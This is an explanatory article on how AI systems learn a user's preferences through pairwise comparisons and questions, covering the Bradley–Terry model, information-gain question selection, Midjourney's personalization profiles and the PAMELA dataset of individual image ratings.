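# How AI systems learn a user's preferences through structured questions and pairwise comparisons

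## How a system learns a person's preferences from questions and choices

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. An image generator, a writing assistant or a recommender can ask a user a few questions, build a model of the user's taste or requirements from the answers, and use it for later requests. For example, the image generator Midjourney builds a style profile from a user's choices between images.

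A system needs to learn a user's preferences because a request leaves most of what the user wants unsaid. Someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse has probably not mentioned the palette, the weather or the angle, but any picture must have all three. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistic research that treats underspecification, the omission of needed detail, as a common feature of human language. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested prompts that specified different subsets of a task's requirements and found that models often behave inconsistently on the requirements left out. The paper considers this a minor problem for a person with a one-off request, who can retry until satisfied, but a serious one for developers, whose prompts must work in many situations. A stored model of a user's taste is more like a developer's prompt, since it has to work for requests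 the user has not yet made.

When a system doesn't know a user's preference, it can assume the average one or ask. Assuming the average requires no effort from the user and works well for people with common tastes. Questions take time and patience, so much of the technical work in this field aims at learning more from fewer answers.

### The loop of asking and updating

Elicitation usually runs as a loop. The system asks a question, uses the answer to update its model of the user, chooses the next question based on the updated model, and eventually stops. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) describes this process for household robots, which have to learn how fast a particular owner wants them to move and how far from obstacles they should stay. The robot starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the tastes the owner might have. It shows two possible movements and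 the owner picks one. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each taste by the probability that someone with that taste would have given that answer. The products are rescaled to add up to one and form the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round. The robot plans only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is generally computationally intractable.

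Some systems learn preferences without using probabilities. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) had a program learn which explanations of a Sudoku move people find easiest to follow. The program keeps one weight for each countable feature of an explanation, such as the number of filled cells it refers to. When the user prefers one explanation to another, the program shifts the weights slightly in favour of the chosen one. A "no preference" answer leaves them unchanged. This method takes little computation, but the weights include no measure of uncertainty. The program therefore counts how often the pairs it has shown differed on each feature, as a rough substitute, and runs for a fixed number of rounds.

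A system that tracks its uncertainty about a user's preferences can use it to decide when to stop asking questions. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends investment portfolios after a short dialogue, which ends once the system's uncertainty about the user's ranking of the portfolios has stayed low for several turns. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty and stop when the penalty for even the best remaining question exceeds the value of the information it is expected to provide. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes the aim as requesting information that bears on the decision and stopping when further questions no longer justify the effort. For example, a system that only has to find someone's favourite of ten sofas doesn't need to find out which one they like least.

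### Question formats

Question formats differ in what the user has to do and in how much information one answer can provide. This information is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Format | What the user does | Most that one answer can carry | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Picks one of two options | 1 bit | One choice gives no sign of how strong the preference is |
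| List | Picks the best of several options | 2 bits for four options | More to inspect before each answer |
| Rating scale | Scores one option | About 2.3 bits on a five-point scale | People use the same scale differently, and drift |
| Multiple choice | Picks one of several descriptions | 2 bits for four answers | Covers only what the designer thought of |
| Open question | Writes or speaks freely | No fixed limit | Takes effort to answer, and someone or something must interpret it |

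Pairwise comparison is the most common format in this literature, although it looks the least efficient on these numbers. One reason is that it is easier for people. Ralph Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, noted that judgments of taste, smell or colour are easier when a person faces few samples at a time. Comparisons can also be more accurate. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks with a hundred online workers each, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or compare pairs. The tasks included judging the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the pitch of piano notes and the distances between cities. In the distance task, workers who compared pairs were wrong 17% of the time. When the researchers converted the other workers' numerical estimates into comparisons, 46% were wrong. Comparing was also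 faster in every task, with a median time of 84 seconds for the whole distance task against 305 seconds with numbers, so people evidently do not compare two things by first scoring each.

However, comparing had the smallest advantage over scoring in the task closest to taste, judging advertising taglines. Workers disagreed with one another 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when scoring. Shah and colleagues advise designers to try both formats on a few questions with known answers, and to use pairs if their error rate is low enough to make up for each comparison giving only one bit of information. That advice is hard to follow for questions of taste, which have no known answers.

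The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of options. Twenty options make 190 pairs, while rating them takes about twenty answers. *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) used a sorting algorithm that chooses each pair based on earlier answers, which would need fewer than ninety comparisons for twenty options. In its tests on compressed and sharpened photographs, forced choices between pairs gave the most consistent measurements of the four methods and took the least time, provided the number of versions was moderate. However, the study measured image quality across observers, not anyone's personal style. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) comes closer to measuring personal preferences. Its participants clearly preferred the ranking built from their own pairwise choices to those built from their star ratings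 or free numerical estimates, although answering every possible pair took them longest.

GUIDE mixes question formats. It can offer two portfolios, ask whether one consideration outweighs another, ask about a firm rule such as a ceiling on risk, or accept free text, which a language model converts into evidence about each dimension of the user's preferences. Tiwari and colleagues tested it on five types of simulated investor, played by a language model, over fifteen questions and a catalogue of 75 portfolios. They measured regret, the utility lost by recommending something other than the best portfolio. The mixed version matched or beat a pairs-only version for the first five questions. After that, for two of the investor types, its recommendations wavered while the pairs-only version kept improving and ended with lower regret. At the first turn, the two versions had nearly equal regret,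 at 0.278 and 0.279, whereas versions without population data and a search for relevant dimensions started above 0.44. Most of the early advantage therefore came from the population data and the search, and little from the question format. The simulated investors also did not get tired or bored, which are major considerations when choosing a format for real users.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from a choice to a model of the user, a system needs an assumption about how tastes produce choices. The standard one starts from utility, a number standing for how much a person likes an option. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two utilities into a probability:

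P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_a − u_b)))

Here u_a and u_b are the utilities of options a and b, and exp is the exponential function. If the utilities are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The option with the higher utility has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 98% if it is 4. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every utility doesn't change them, and a utility of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other utilities.

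The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone observed that a person who judges the same two handwriting samples on different occasions does not always favour the same one. He supposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever impression is stronger at that moment. How often one sample wins then measures how far apart the two lie on the person's scale. Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal curve. Bradley and Milton Terry, working on taste tests of food, published the version with the formula above in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed it for chess players in the late 1920s. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, report that Thurstone's curve and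 the Bradley–Terry curve usually give very similar results in practice. They also describe an extension to lists, in which an option's chance of being chosen first is exp of its utility divided by the sum of exp(utility) over every option in the list. An image with utility 2 beats a single rival at 0 in 88% of choices, and beats three such rivals at once in 71%.

In its original form, the model gives each item its own utility, so it can't predict how a user will judge an image they have never seen. Systems for personal taste therefore usually compute utility from features, most often as a weighted sum, with one weight for muted colour, another for symmetry, and so on. A choice between two images then shifts the weights, which apply to every future image. However, some tastes don't fit a weighted sum. A user who likes muted landscapes but vivid portraits will look inconsistent unless some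 feature captures the combination of colour and subject.

One assumption of the model is that each option has a single utility for the person, the same in every question. This means that odds multiply. If a user picks a over b at odds of 3 to 1, and b over c at 2 to 1, the user must pick a over c at 6 to 1. The model therefore can't describe someone who reliably picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer testing well. Where it failed, one or more of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the judgment whenever such a product appeared. The same problem could arise in a set of landscapes where one picture contains a face. The model also assumes that utilities stay the same over time, but research on kidney allocation has found people giving different answers when the same question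 is repeated.

The second assumption is that errors are independent, so each choice is a separate random draw given the utilities. Thurstone saw that this could fail within a single pair, because a generous mood can make a person rate both samples higher, while contrast can make a good sample look better and the other look worse. It can also fail between questions. If a user remembers an earlier answer and repeats it to be consistent, the model counts the repeated answer as new evidence when it isn't.

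Some methods make stronger assumptions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes that the person has one true utility function and that there are no errors in their responses or in how they are recorded. Each answer therefore rules out every taste that contradicts it. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but a single wrong or misrecorded answer can permanently exclude the true taste. Under Bradley–Terry, a contradictory answer only makes a taste less probable.

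### An example with two tastes

Suppose a user prefers either muted or vivid images, and the system initially assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. The kind the user prefers has a utility 2 higher than the other. The system shows one muted and one vivid image. The formula gives a probability of 0.88 that a user who prefers muted images picks the muted one, and 0.12 that a user who prefers vivid images picks it, on a whim or by mistake.

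The user picks the muted image. Bayes' rule gives the probability that this is a lover of muted images:

0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second muted choice raises the probability that the user prefers muted to 98%. If the second choice is vivid instead, the two answers cancel and the probability returns to 50%. Each muted choice multiplies the odds in favour of muted by about 7.4, and each vivid choice divides them by the same amount.

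After one muted answer, the posterior for a muted taste is 88%, but the chance that the next choice will be muted is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. The chance is lower because the system may have the wrong taste and the user may act out of character. Even a system that had the taste right could predict no more than 88% of this user's choices. A user's inconsistency limits the score in the same way on any test that scores a preference model on later choices.

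In this example, only the difference between the two counts matters, so seven muted choices and five vivid ones leave the system at 98% for muted, the same as two muted choices in a row. To a human observer, that record looks like someone who hardly cares, but the system cannot reach that conclusion because the designer did not include indifference as a possibility. If indifference is added as a third possibility and all three start with equal odds, the same twelve answers give indifference a probability of 96%. Both calculations are correct, and the results differ only because the designer allowed for different sets of tastes.

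### Choosing the next question

A question wastes the user's time if the system can already predict the answer. Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is, in bits. If the system assigns two possible answers probabilities of 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, it is about 0.29 bits. One possible rule is therefore to always ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

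The rule fails because an answer can be unpredictable in two ways. The system may not yet have learned the user's taste, or the user may have no taste in the matter and be choosing at random. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, separate the two. They compute information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user, as a subtraction:

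information gain = uncertainty of the answer now − average uncertainty of the answer if the system knew the user's taste

In the example, the two possible first answers are equally likely, so uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. If the system knew the user's taste, the odds would still be 88:12, leaving 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The expected gain is the difference, about 0.47 bits. The same gain can be calculated from uncertainty about the user's taste, which starts at 1 bit and falls to 0.53 whichever image the user picks. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) gives both forms, which are mathematically equal. Houlsby and colleagues prefer to calculate uncertainty about the answer because it has only two possible values, while a description of someone's taste may have hundreds of dimensions.

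Suppose the system has already identified a user as indifferent between muted and vivid. The user's answer is a coin flip, which carries one full bit of uncertainty. Knowing the user's taste would not reduce that uncertainty, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. A system that always chose the most unpredictable question would still keep asking this one.

Bıyık and colleagues found that a popular method, volume removal, can produce questions that people can't answer. It looks for the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the remaining possible tastes. For a robot that might move at anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, it proposes a choice between 4.9 and 5.1, which splits the range in half but is too close for a person to judge. The researchers also proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under this method. The method had worked in practice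 only because the search procedures tended to miss the highest-scoring question. Under information gain, identical options score lowest. In a study with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer, and in the simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour that the system learned from them. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an efficient question need not be hard. With a good pair, people with different plausible tastes would choose differently, and each would find the choice easy.

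Pairs can also be too easy. Foschini and colleagues noticed that after a few rounds, their baseline method often paired an explanation with a second one that was no better on any feature, which made the user's choice obvious. To prevent this, they required the second explanation to be better than the first on at least one feature.

The expected gain from a question also shrinks as the system learns. After one muted choice in the example, a similar question has an expected gain of about 0.21 bits, less than half that of the first. Under the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, a designer who values the user's effort at 0.3 bits per question would stop after one question.

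All of these figures depend on how much noise the system assumes before the user answers. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which fits vibration patterns to one person's liking, asks users how confident they are in each choice. Because that rating comes only after the choice, it scores candidate pairs with a fixed, nominal noise level. Tiwari and colleagues had a related problem when they used expected gain to choose between question formats. The system kept choosing some formats whose actual gains rarely matched the estimates, so the designers had to add a correction for each format's recent record.

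A deeper objection is that information about a user is not always useful. Houlsby and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores the decision to be made, but defend it partly because the decision is often unknown in advance and demanding to model. A system that uses this measure may ask about fine distinctions that would never change its output. GUIDE partly avoids this by measuring uncertainty over the ranking of the portfolios, so an answer that leaves the order unchanged has no value. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) moves in the other direction, favouring questions that are informative about the hidden structure connecting a user's preferences rather than questions whose answers are merely uncertain. Which approach is better depends on whether the answers serve a single decision or a profile that the system will use for years.

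### One person's taste and the pooled taste of many

Developers of language models use the same formula to train a reward model, which predicts how much people in general will like an output. They pool choices between outputs from many people, so a utility no longer describes one person's preferences. Suppose that 88 people in a hundred always choose the muted image and 12 always choose the vivid one. The muted image wins 88% of the pooled comparisons, and the model fits a gap of 2 between the two utilities. It would fit the same gap to a single wavering user who chose the muted image 88% of the time. That user's other choices are noise, whereas the 12 people consistently prefer the vivid image, so a system that gives everyone muted images gets their preference wrong every time.

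Bradley reports an early case from the 1952 paper. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each taster judged each pair of diets five times, so a diet could win at most ten times per taster. The first taster chose diet one once and the other two seven times each. The second chose diet one seven times, diet two five times and diet three three times. The combined totals are 8, 12 and 10 wins out of a possible 20, which make it look as if neither taster had strong preferences. Bradley's analysis traced the effect of diet in these data to the disagreement between the tasters. Thurstone had warned of this problem in 1927. He thought it safe to extend his law from one observer to a group only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against some element of the thing judged.

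Query selection also helps when a system pools answers from many people. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, choose questions by expected information gain to estimate a population's preferences. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) has voters compare pairs of responses because asking them to state their utilities outright would demand too much. Pooling lets a system spread a thousand questions over a thousand people, but a system that learns one person's taste is limited to the questions that person is willing to answer. It also faces a cold start, because it begins with no data on a new user.

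Pooled data can reduce the cold-start problem by supplying the prior. GUIDE takes its prior from a national survey of American investors, matching each new user to the segment of the population they resemble. The user's own answers then move the estimate away from that prior, and a stronger prior takes more answers to overcome. Suppose 88% of the population in the muted-or-vivid example liked vivid images, and the system started every new user at that estimate. If a user preferred muted images and always chose them, the system's estimate that they prefer muted images would reach 50% after one answer and 88% after two.

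## Midjourney's personalization profiles

Midjourney's personalization feature uses a profile built from a user's choices to fill in what their later prompts leave out. When the company released the first test version in June 2024, it explained in *Personalization (--p)* that its algorithms usually fill these gaps with "the combined biases and preferences of our community". For example, someone who asks for a picture of a home gets the kind that Midjourney's users as a group tend to favour. Personalization gives the user's own choices more weight.

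Midjourney has not disclosed how its algorithm models users' choices, which image features it tracks, or how it decides which images to show. The evidence on how well personalization works comes from Midjourney's statements, users, and informal tests at niji・journey, an anime image generator that the company Spellbrush develops with Midjourney.

### From pairs to a scrolling list

In the 2024 test, Midjourney learned users' preferences from their choices between pairs of images on a ranking page and from their likes in the public gallery. After roughly 200 choices or likes, users could add `--p` to a prompt to apply their taste. Midjourney warned that the effect would shift subtly as they rated more pairs, and that updates to the algorithm might also change it. On 30 July 2024, the company released V6.1 of its image model with a new personalization model, which Midjourney's *Version 6.1*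 credited with "improved nuance, surprise, and accuracy".

Personalization became available in niji・journey in September 2024, again with a minimum of 200 ratings. In *Personalization for Niji*, Midjourney estimated that these take about five minutes, or a second and a half each, so a profile records first impressions.

In December 2024, Midjourney announced in *Profiles and Moodboards* that users could keep several profiles and start one with 40 ratings. It said a profile would be fairly stable by 200 ratings, and that users would still notice an improvement at 2,000 but "shouldn't practically need 10,000 anymore". The same release introduced moodboards, collections of images that guide the generator's style. AlternativeTo reported in *Midjourney introduces a new moodboard feature & enhanced AI model customization* (2024) that users could also share moodboards.

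With V7, released on 3 April 2025, Midjourney turned personalization on by default for the first time. Users had to unlock it before they could use the model, but could switch it off afterwards. Midjourney's *V7 Alpha* again gives the time needed to unlock it as about five minutes, and Digital Watch's *Midjourney's V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality* gives the requirement as around 200 images. Previously, only people who sought out the ranking page had a profile, but now everyone who wanted to use the newest model had to make one, including people with no strong views about images.

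Users could keep their V7 profiles in the test version of V8 when it appeared in March 2026, according to Midjourney's *V8 Alpha*. V8.1 followed on 30 April, and Midjourney's *Version* lists an unlocked profile, which V7 and V8 share, as a requirement for using V8.1.

Also in 2026, Midjourney moved away from pairwise comparisons. Its *Personalization and Web Updates* introduced a web page where users build a profile by scrolling through a list of images and clicking. The company expected this to be faster, more accurate and more fun, and to spare users the anxiety of comparing images one against one, but it published no measurements to support this.

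The change is notable because researchers often prefer pairs because they believe people find them easy. However, experiments such as those of Shah and colleagues compared pairs with numerical scores, not with a list to click through. With pairs, the user also has to choose when they like both images or neither, which could explain some of the anxiety. In a list, the user can ignore images that don't interest them. But an image without a click is ambiguous, since the user may have disliked it or scrolled past without looking.

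Midjourney released V8.2 on 24 July 2026, according to Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's posts. In *Version 8.2*, Midjourney promised a "much larger and improved pool of images" for building profiles and a much better grasp of personal taste, especially for users with many ratings.

### Profiles, codes and moodboards

A user has one global profile and can add others for particular projects. niji・journey's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) explains the difference most clearly and calls the added profiles "multi-profiles". Moodboards work alongside both kinds.

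| | Global profile | Project profile | Moodboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from | Images the user ranks | Images the user ranks | Images the user uploads, links to or takes from their own gallery |
| Changes when | The user ranks more images or, very slightly, likes images while browsing | The user ranks more images | The user adds or removes images |
| Name | Fixed | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user |

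Likes don't change a project profile, so an illustrator can like images while browsing without altering a style they have built for a client. Separate profiles also suit people whose taste depends on the job, such as a designer who makes both horror posters and picture books and would otherwise have to combine conflicting choices in one profile. A moodboard requires no comparisons, but the user must already have images that show what they want, whereas ranking only requires them to recognise it.

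When a user submits a personalized prompt, Midjourney adds a short code, such as 4oo6dtf, that identifies the profile as it was at that moment. Further ratings produce new codes, but since V6.1 an old code restores both the data and the personalization model behind the original image. Users who liked last month's results can therefore return to them, which partly makes up for the instability the company warned of in 2024. Moodboards have a permanent ID for the latest version and codes for earlier ones. According to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, the codes keep working after the user deletes the board.

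Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page from the V6 period, explains that users can also generate images with someone else's profile by putting that person's code after `--p`. Using two codes in one prompt blends the two profiles, provided both belong to the same model. niji・journey illustrates this with cats sipping tea in a café, drawn once with each code and once with both. Users can combine ranking profiles with moodboards in a similar way.

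A setting called stylize controls how strongly the profile affects the image. It runs from 0, which turns the effect off, to 1,000, and defaults to 100. Midjourney encouraged users to raise it to the maximum for the V8 test. The setting applies to the whole profile, so a user who likes its colours but not its faces cannot strengthen only the colours. This matters because a profile affects more than style. Midjourney says that personalization for niji changes "all elements of the images".

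The code does not show what the system has learned about a user, who has to generate images to find out. Midjourney has recently made this easier with live previews, which show the current prompt in various styles before the user generates anything. According to Releasebot, Midjourney began testing the previews in September 2026, and by early October they also worked with profiles. Users can also compare images made with and without personalization, but for a time this was unreliable on the company's test site. Midjourney's *Changelog* (2026) lists an August fix for a bug that applied personalization while it was switched off.

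A profile can also make images less varied. niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026) says more generally that people want a wide range of options before they know what they want, and consistent results afterwards. The model's developers treat prompt length as a sign of how much the user has already decided. Short prompts now give more varied images than long ones, and improved moodboards help users keep a style fixed.

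### How well the profiles capture taste

Midjourney's announcements give no figure for how often a profile predicts its owner's next choice, the measure researchers use on public datasets. niji・journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024) comes closest, with two informal tests.

In the first, participants ranked pairs of images, and the developers built a personal style for each of them. They generated pictures in many categories with these styles, shuffled them into one stack and asked participants to pick their favourites. The developer who wrote the account found many of the pictures dubious, but reports that participants picked the ones made in their own style every time. This is a better test than asking people whether they like their own profile, because each person's pictures were mixed with those made for others. The account does not give the number of participants or pictures,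 or how often people would have picked their own style by chance.

The second test was accidental. During early development, the team invited ten people to make about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser then admitted that two people had not turned up and that he had done the ratings three times himself. niji・journey concludes that at 10,000 ratings a style is as unique as a fingerprint. This is good evidence that one person's ratings can produce the same profile repeatedly. It is weaker evidence that the profile matches what he likes, since a system could be consistently wrong about someone. The profiles also used far more ratings than the minimum of 200 that niji later set. Making 10,000 ratings would take more than four hours at a second and a half each.

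The developers also found that style is hard to separate from subject matter. Some styles produced unusually handsome men, and all of those styles belonged to women. When the prompt was a cat in pajamas, cat lovers' styles produced very different pictures from other people's. The developers suggest that people stylize what they care about. These are observations by a small team, without counts. In practice, a user who picks only pictures of women will get a style that draws men badly, so niji・journey advises users to judge each picture as an example of its category, even if they dislike the category.

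Midjourney also tells users to skip any pair in which they find both pictures unappealing. Its developers consider 200 ratings of pictures a user really likes more useful than 1,000 ratings of pictures they don't. This advice doesn't follow from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice between two bad pictures is no less useful than one between two good ones. But a person choosing between two pictures they dislike may pick the one with less distorted hands, which reveals little about the style they want.

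### Gwern's 5,445 ratings

The pseudonymous writer Gwern tested the pairwise version of the feature in 2024, making 5,445 ratings in about a week. His profile counteracted the default Midjourney look, which he describes as heavy on colour and on single, centred figures, especially sexualized women. But he felt that ratings after about the first 400 added very little. His summary, *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, calls the feature "inefficient, noisy, and crude" but still recommends it. He advises users to rate images until personalization starts to work and then stop.

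The figure of 400 is Gwern's impression, since he did not check whether his profile predicted his choices any better at 5,000 ratings than at 400. But it roughly fits Midjourney's later statement that profiles are fairly stable by 200 ratings and improve somewhat up to 2,000.

He blamed the waste partly on the images. Many were malformed, meaningless or softcore pornography, and much of the rest showed similar interiors, food or glossy marketing. The same images kept coming back. He also objected that the system seemed to pair images at random and ignore his earlier answers. Photographs of swimsuit models appeared every few comparisons, long after he had made his dislike of them clear. He also had to pass dozens of attention checks between comparisons.

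Gwern suspected that the ranking page might be serving Midjourney's own needs ahead of his. The company does use ratings for both. In its announcement of the V8 test, Midjourney called rating images the best way to help improve the model, and in its help index, *Using the Website*, it invites users to complete tasks "for rewards and Personalization". Ranking images by general appeal requires showing the same image many times against different rivals, whereas a system learning one person's taste usually does better with new images. Ranking by general appeal would therefore explain the repeats that annoyed Gwern, but so would a small pool of images.

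### The swimsuit photograph and the De Stijl painting

Gwern's main example is a choice between a photograph of an Instagram swimsuit model and a painting in the style of De Stijl, the Dutch movement known for straight lines and primary colours. If the user picks the painting, they may prefer paintings to photographs, abstract shapes to people, or primary colours to skin tones. Or they may dislike swimsuits, Instagram, or a flaw in that particular photograph. The comparison is confounded, meaning that the images differ in several ways at once and nobody can tell which difference led to the choice.

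The more ways two images differ, the less a choice between them reveals about any one taste. Suppose a system tracks three tastes: painting or photograph, abstract shapes or people, and primary colours or soft ones. It starts with even odds on each, and an image gains a utility advantage of 2 for each of the user's tastes it matches better than the other image. After the user picks the De Stijl painting, the probability that they prefer paintings to photographs rises from 50% to 72%. If the system had instead shown the same model in the same colours, once painted and once photographed, and the user had chosen the painting, the probability would have risen to 88%. If the two images had differed in 25 such respects, it would have risen to only 58%.

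Gwern concludes that such a comparison reveals little, and that the two images should be as similar as possible apart from their aesthetics. A controlled pair does reveal more about any single taste, but a mixed pair reveals more in total. With three tastes, the mixed pair's expected information gain is 0.60 bits, compared with 0.47 for the controlled pair, because the answer gives information about all three. Over many random pairs, the other differences tend to cancel out, and a system can infer which tastes explain the choices.

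This favourable result depends on generous assumptions. The system must track the features the user responds to, the user must weigh them all as consistently as they would weigh one, and the features must vary independently in the pool. If nearly all the photographs showed swimsuit models, a user who rejected them all might dislike photographs or dislike swimsuits, and more pairs from that pool would not reveal which. The repetitive pool Gwern complained about therefore limits what the system can learn.

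Similar pairs have limits too. Two images can be so alike that the user can't tell them apart, as with the robot speeds in Bıyık and colleagues' example. And if style depends on subject matter, as niji's developers observed, comparing two styles of portrait may reveal nothing about which landscapes the user would like.

It was also unclear what users were supposed to judge. The ranking page showed the prompt behind each image, and many attractive images did not follow their prompts. Gwern did not know how to take this into account, so he ignored the prompts and voted according to taste. A user who read the prompts carefully might have chosen a plainer image because it followed its prompt, and the system would have recorded that vote in the same way, even though it was only partly about taste.

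### Counting the bits

Gwern also argues that a good preference model should soon be able to predict more than 95% of his choices, and that asking about them is then a waste of time. He calculates that a comparison with 50:50 odds is worth more than three times as much as one with 95:5 odds.

The arithmetic is correct, but it measures entropy rather than information gain, so it counts an indifferent user's random choices as fully informative. A system that looked for 50:50 pairs could therefore show users many pairs of images they have no preference between.

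Gwern asks for pairs about which the model is "genuinely uncertain", which is close to the right criterion. His summary recommends active learning, in which the system selects the questions it learns from. He guessed that with better-chosen pairs, 50 comparisons could achieve what had taken him more than 1,500. Nobody outside Midjourney could test that guess on its system, because the test would require control over which images are shown.

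### The pull towards glossy images

One of Gwern's complaints is that he had to force himself not to vote for glossy, high-quality but unoriginal images, particularly after a long session. If tired users vote for such images, their later ratings could pull a profile back towards the popular taste it was meant to replace. A system that needs fewer answers would reduce this problem and save time.

Gwern sees the same tendency in how developers tune image models for everyone. A model that wins most random comparisons will tend to produce safe images. But users often make many pictures and keep one. He would rather have a model whose best image out of a hundred beats any rival's best, although he admits this is much harder to train for.

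The two goals can favour different models. Suppose model A's images always have a utility of 1, while model B's have a utility of 0 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise. In single random comparisons, A wins about 66% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If a user makes a hundred images with each model and compares the best image from each, B wins about 95% of the time. A developer who looked only at single comparisons would choose the model this user would like less.

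### Replies and later changes

A user called flipvertical replied to Gwern with a more favourable experience. They had ranked about 2,000 images, probably skipping 30%, and considered most of them "crap" that they would never want to generate. Even so, they said the profile captured some of their key tastes, including a feeling for narrative detail that they found hard to describe. They called this "really mysterious". One explanation may be that random pairs can separate tastes over time, since even a choice between two poor images can reflect a preference for the one with more of a story. But this is one person's judgment of their own profile, made without the shuffled stack used in niji's test. Another commenter, who had just spent 90 minutes ranking images, agreed completely with Gwern and considered the time wasted.

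Both users saw a real effect and thought the images were bad. They differ mainly on whether the result was worth the effort, which Midjourney has since reduced. The 40-rating start and the faster stabilisation of December 2024 address Gwern's complaint about inefficiency most directly. With the scrolling list, users no longer have to choose between a swimsuit photograph and a De Stijl painting, although a click on the painting still doesn't show whether they liked its colours or its shapes. The larger pool in V8.2 should mean fewer repeats and, if the improvement is as the company describes, fewer malformed images. Midjourney also says V8.2 works especially well for people with many ratings, which is relevant to Gwern's plateau at 400, but it gave no measurements for that claim either.

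The company's announcements of these changes mention neither the attention checks nor Gwern's main proposal, which is that the system should choose its next images based on what it has yet to learn about the user.

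## PAMELA: how well individual taste in images can be predicted

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a public test of what profiles like Midjourney's are meant to do. In April 2026 the team released PAMELA, a dataset of individual people's ratings of generated images, with a model that predicts those ratings. Their results help show how much a system can learn about one person's taste beyond what people like in general.

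### The ratings

The team made 5,077 images with two recent image generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 2,000 imitate artworks and 3,100 look like photographs, from food and architecture to film scenes. The prompts varied style and subject separately, so that a model could distinguish a person's taste in style from their taste in subject. This avoids some of the confounding that Gwern complained about at Midjourney.

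About 200 people rated the images one at a time on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". The instructions were to consider how beautiful the image was, how much they liked it and how drawn to it they were. Each person rated 365 images on average, and 15 people rated each image, for a total of about 70,000 ratings. Most public datasets of generated images have only one to four ratings per image, so they contain few cases of several people judging the same image differently.

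The researchers kept 27 people out of training altogether to test a cold start. All the test images were also absent from training.

### How the predictor works

The predictor first uses an existing neural network to turn an image and its prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar content. A second network does the same for short written descriptions of the person (such as age, gender and experience with art) and of the image (such as its style and mood).

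The predictor also has a user embedding for each person in the training data, which is a list of numbers with no set meaning. Training adjusts these numbers until they help to predict that person's ratings, so they can capture tastes that age or gender would not reveal. A small neural network combines all these inputs into one predicted rating. The researchers added two older datasets to the training data, one of photographs and one of artworks. The artwork ratings come from *LAPIS* (Maerten, 2025), a collection compiled with the help of art historians.

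A new user has no user embedding, so the system estimates one:

1. The user rates 15 images.
2. The system averages the embeddings of those images, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. The result is a rough summary of what the user likes.
3. It compares this summary with the same kind of summary for every training user and finds the five most similar people.
4. It blends the user embeddings of those five people, giving more weight to closer matches.

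The weight of each of the five people depends on s, the similarity between their summary and the new user's:

weight = exp(s/0.1) / (sum of exp(s/0.1) over all five people)

For example, someone with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 2.7 times the weight of someone with a similarity of 0.8.

The summary in step 2 is crude. It weights each image in proportion to the user's rating, so even an image they disliked counts towards what they like. It also depends on which images the user happened to see, so two people with the same taste can get different summaries.

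### Accuracy for new users

Maerten and colleagues tested the predictor on pairs of images that the same person had rated, counting how often it gave the higher score to the image the person had rated higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the 27 new users, the predictor was right 66.3% of the time. HPSv3, the best general reward model in the comparison, reached 64.3% with no information about the user.

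This two-point lead depends on the settings. With five rated images per user, accuracy was about 64%, no better than HPSv3. With 20 or 25 images it was about 65%, lower than with 15. More information about a person should not make predictions worse, so some of these differences are probably noise from a small sample. The 66.3% is also the highest of the test results reported for eleven combinations of settings, so it is probably slightly too high.

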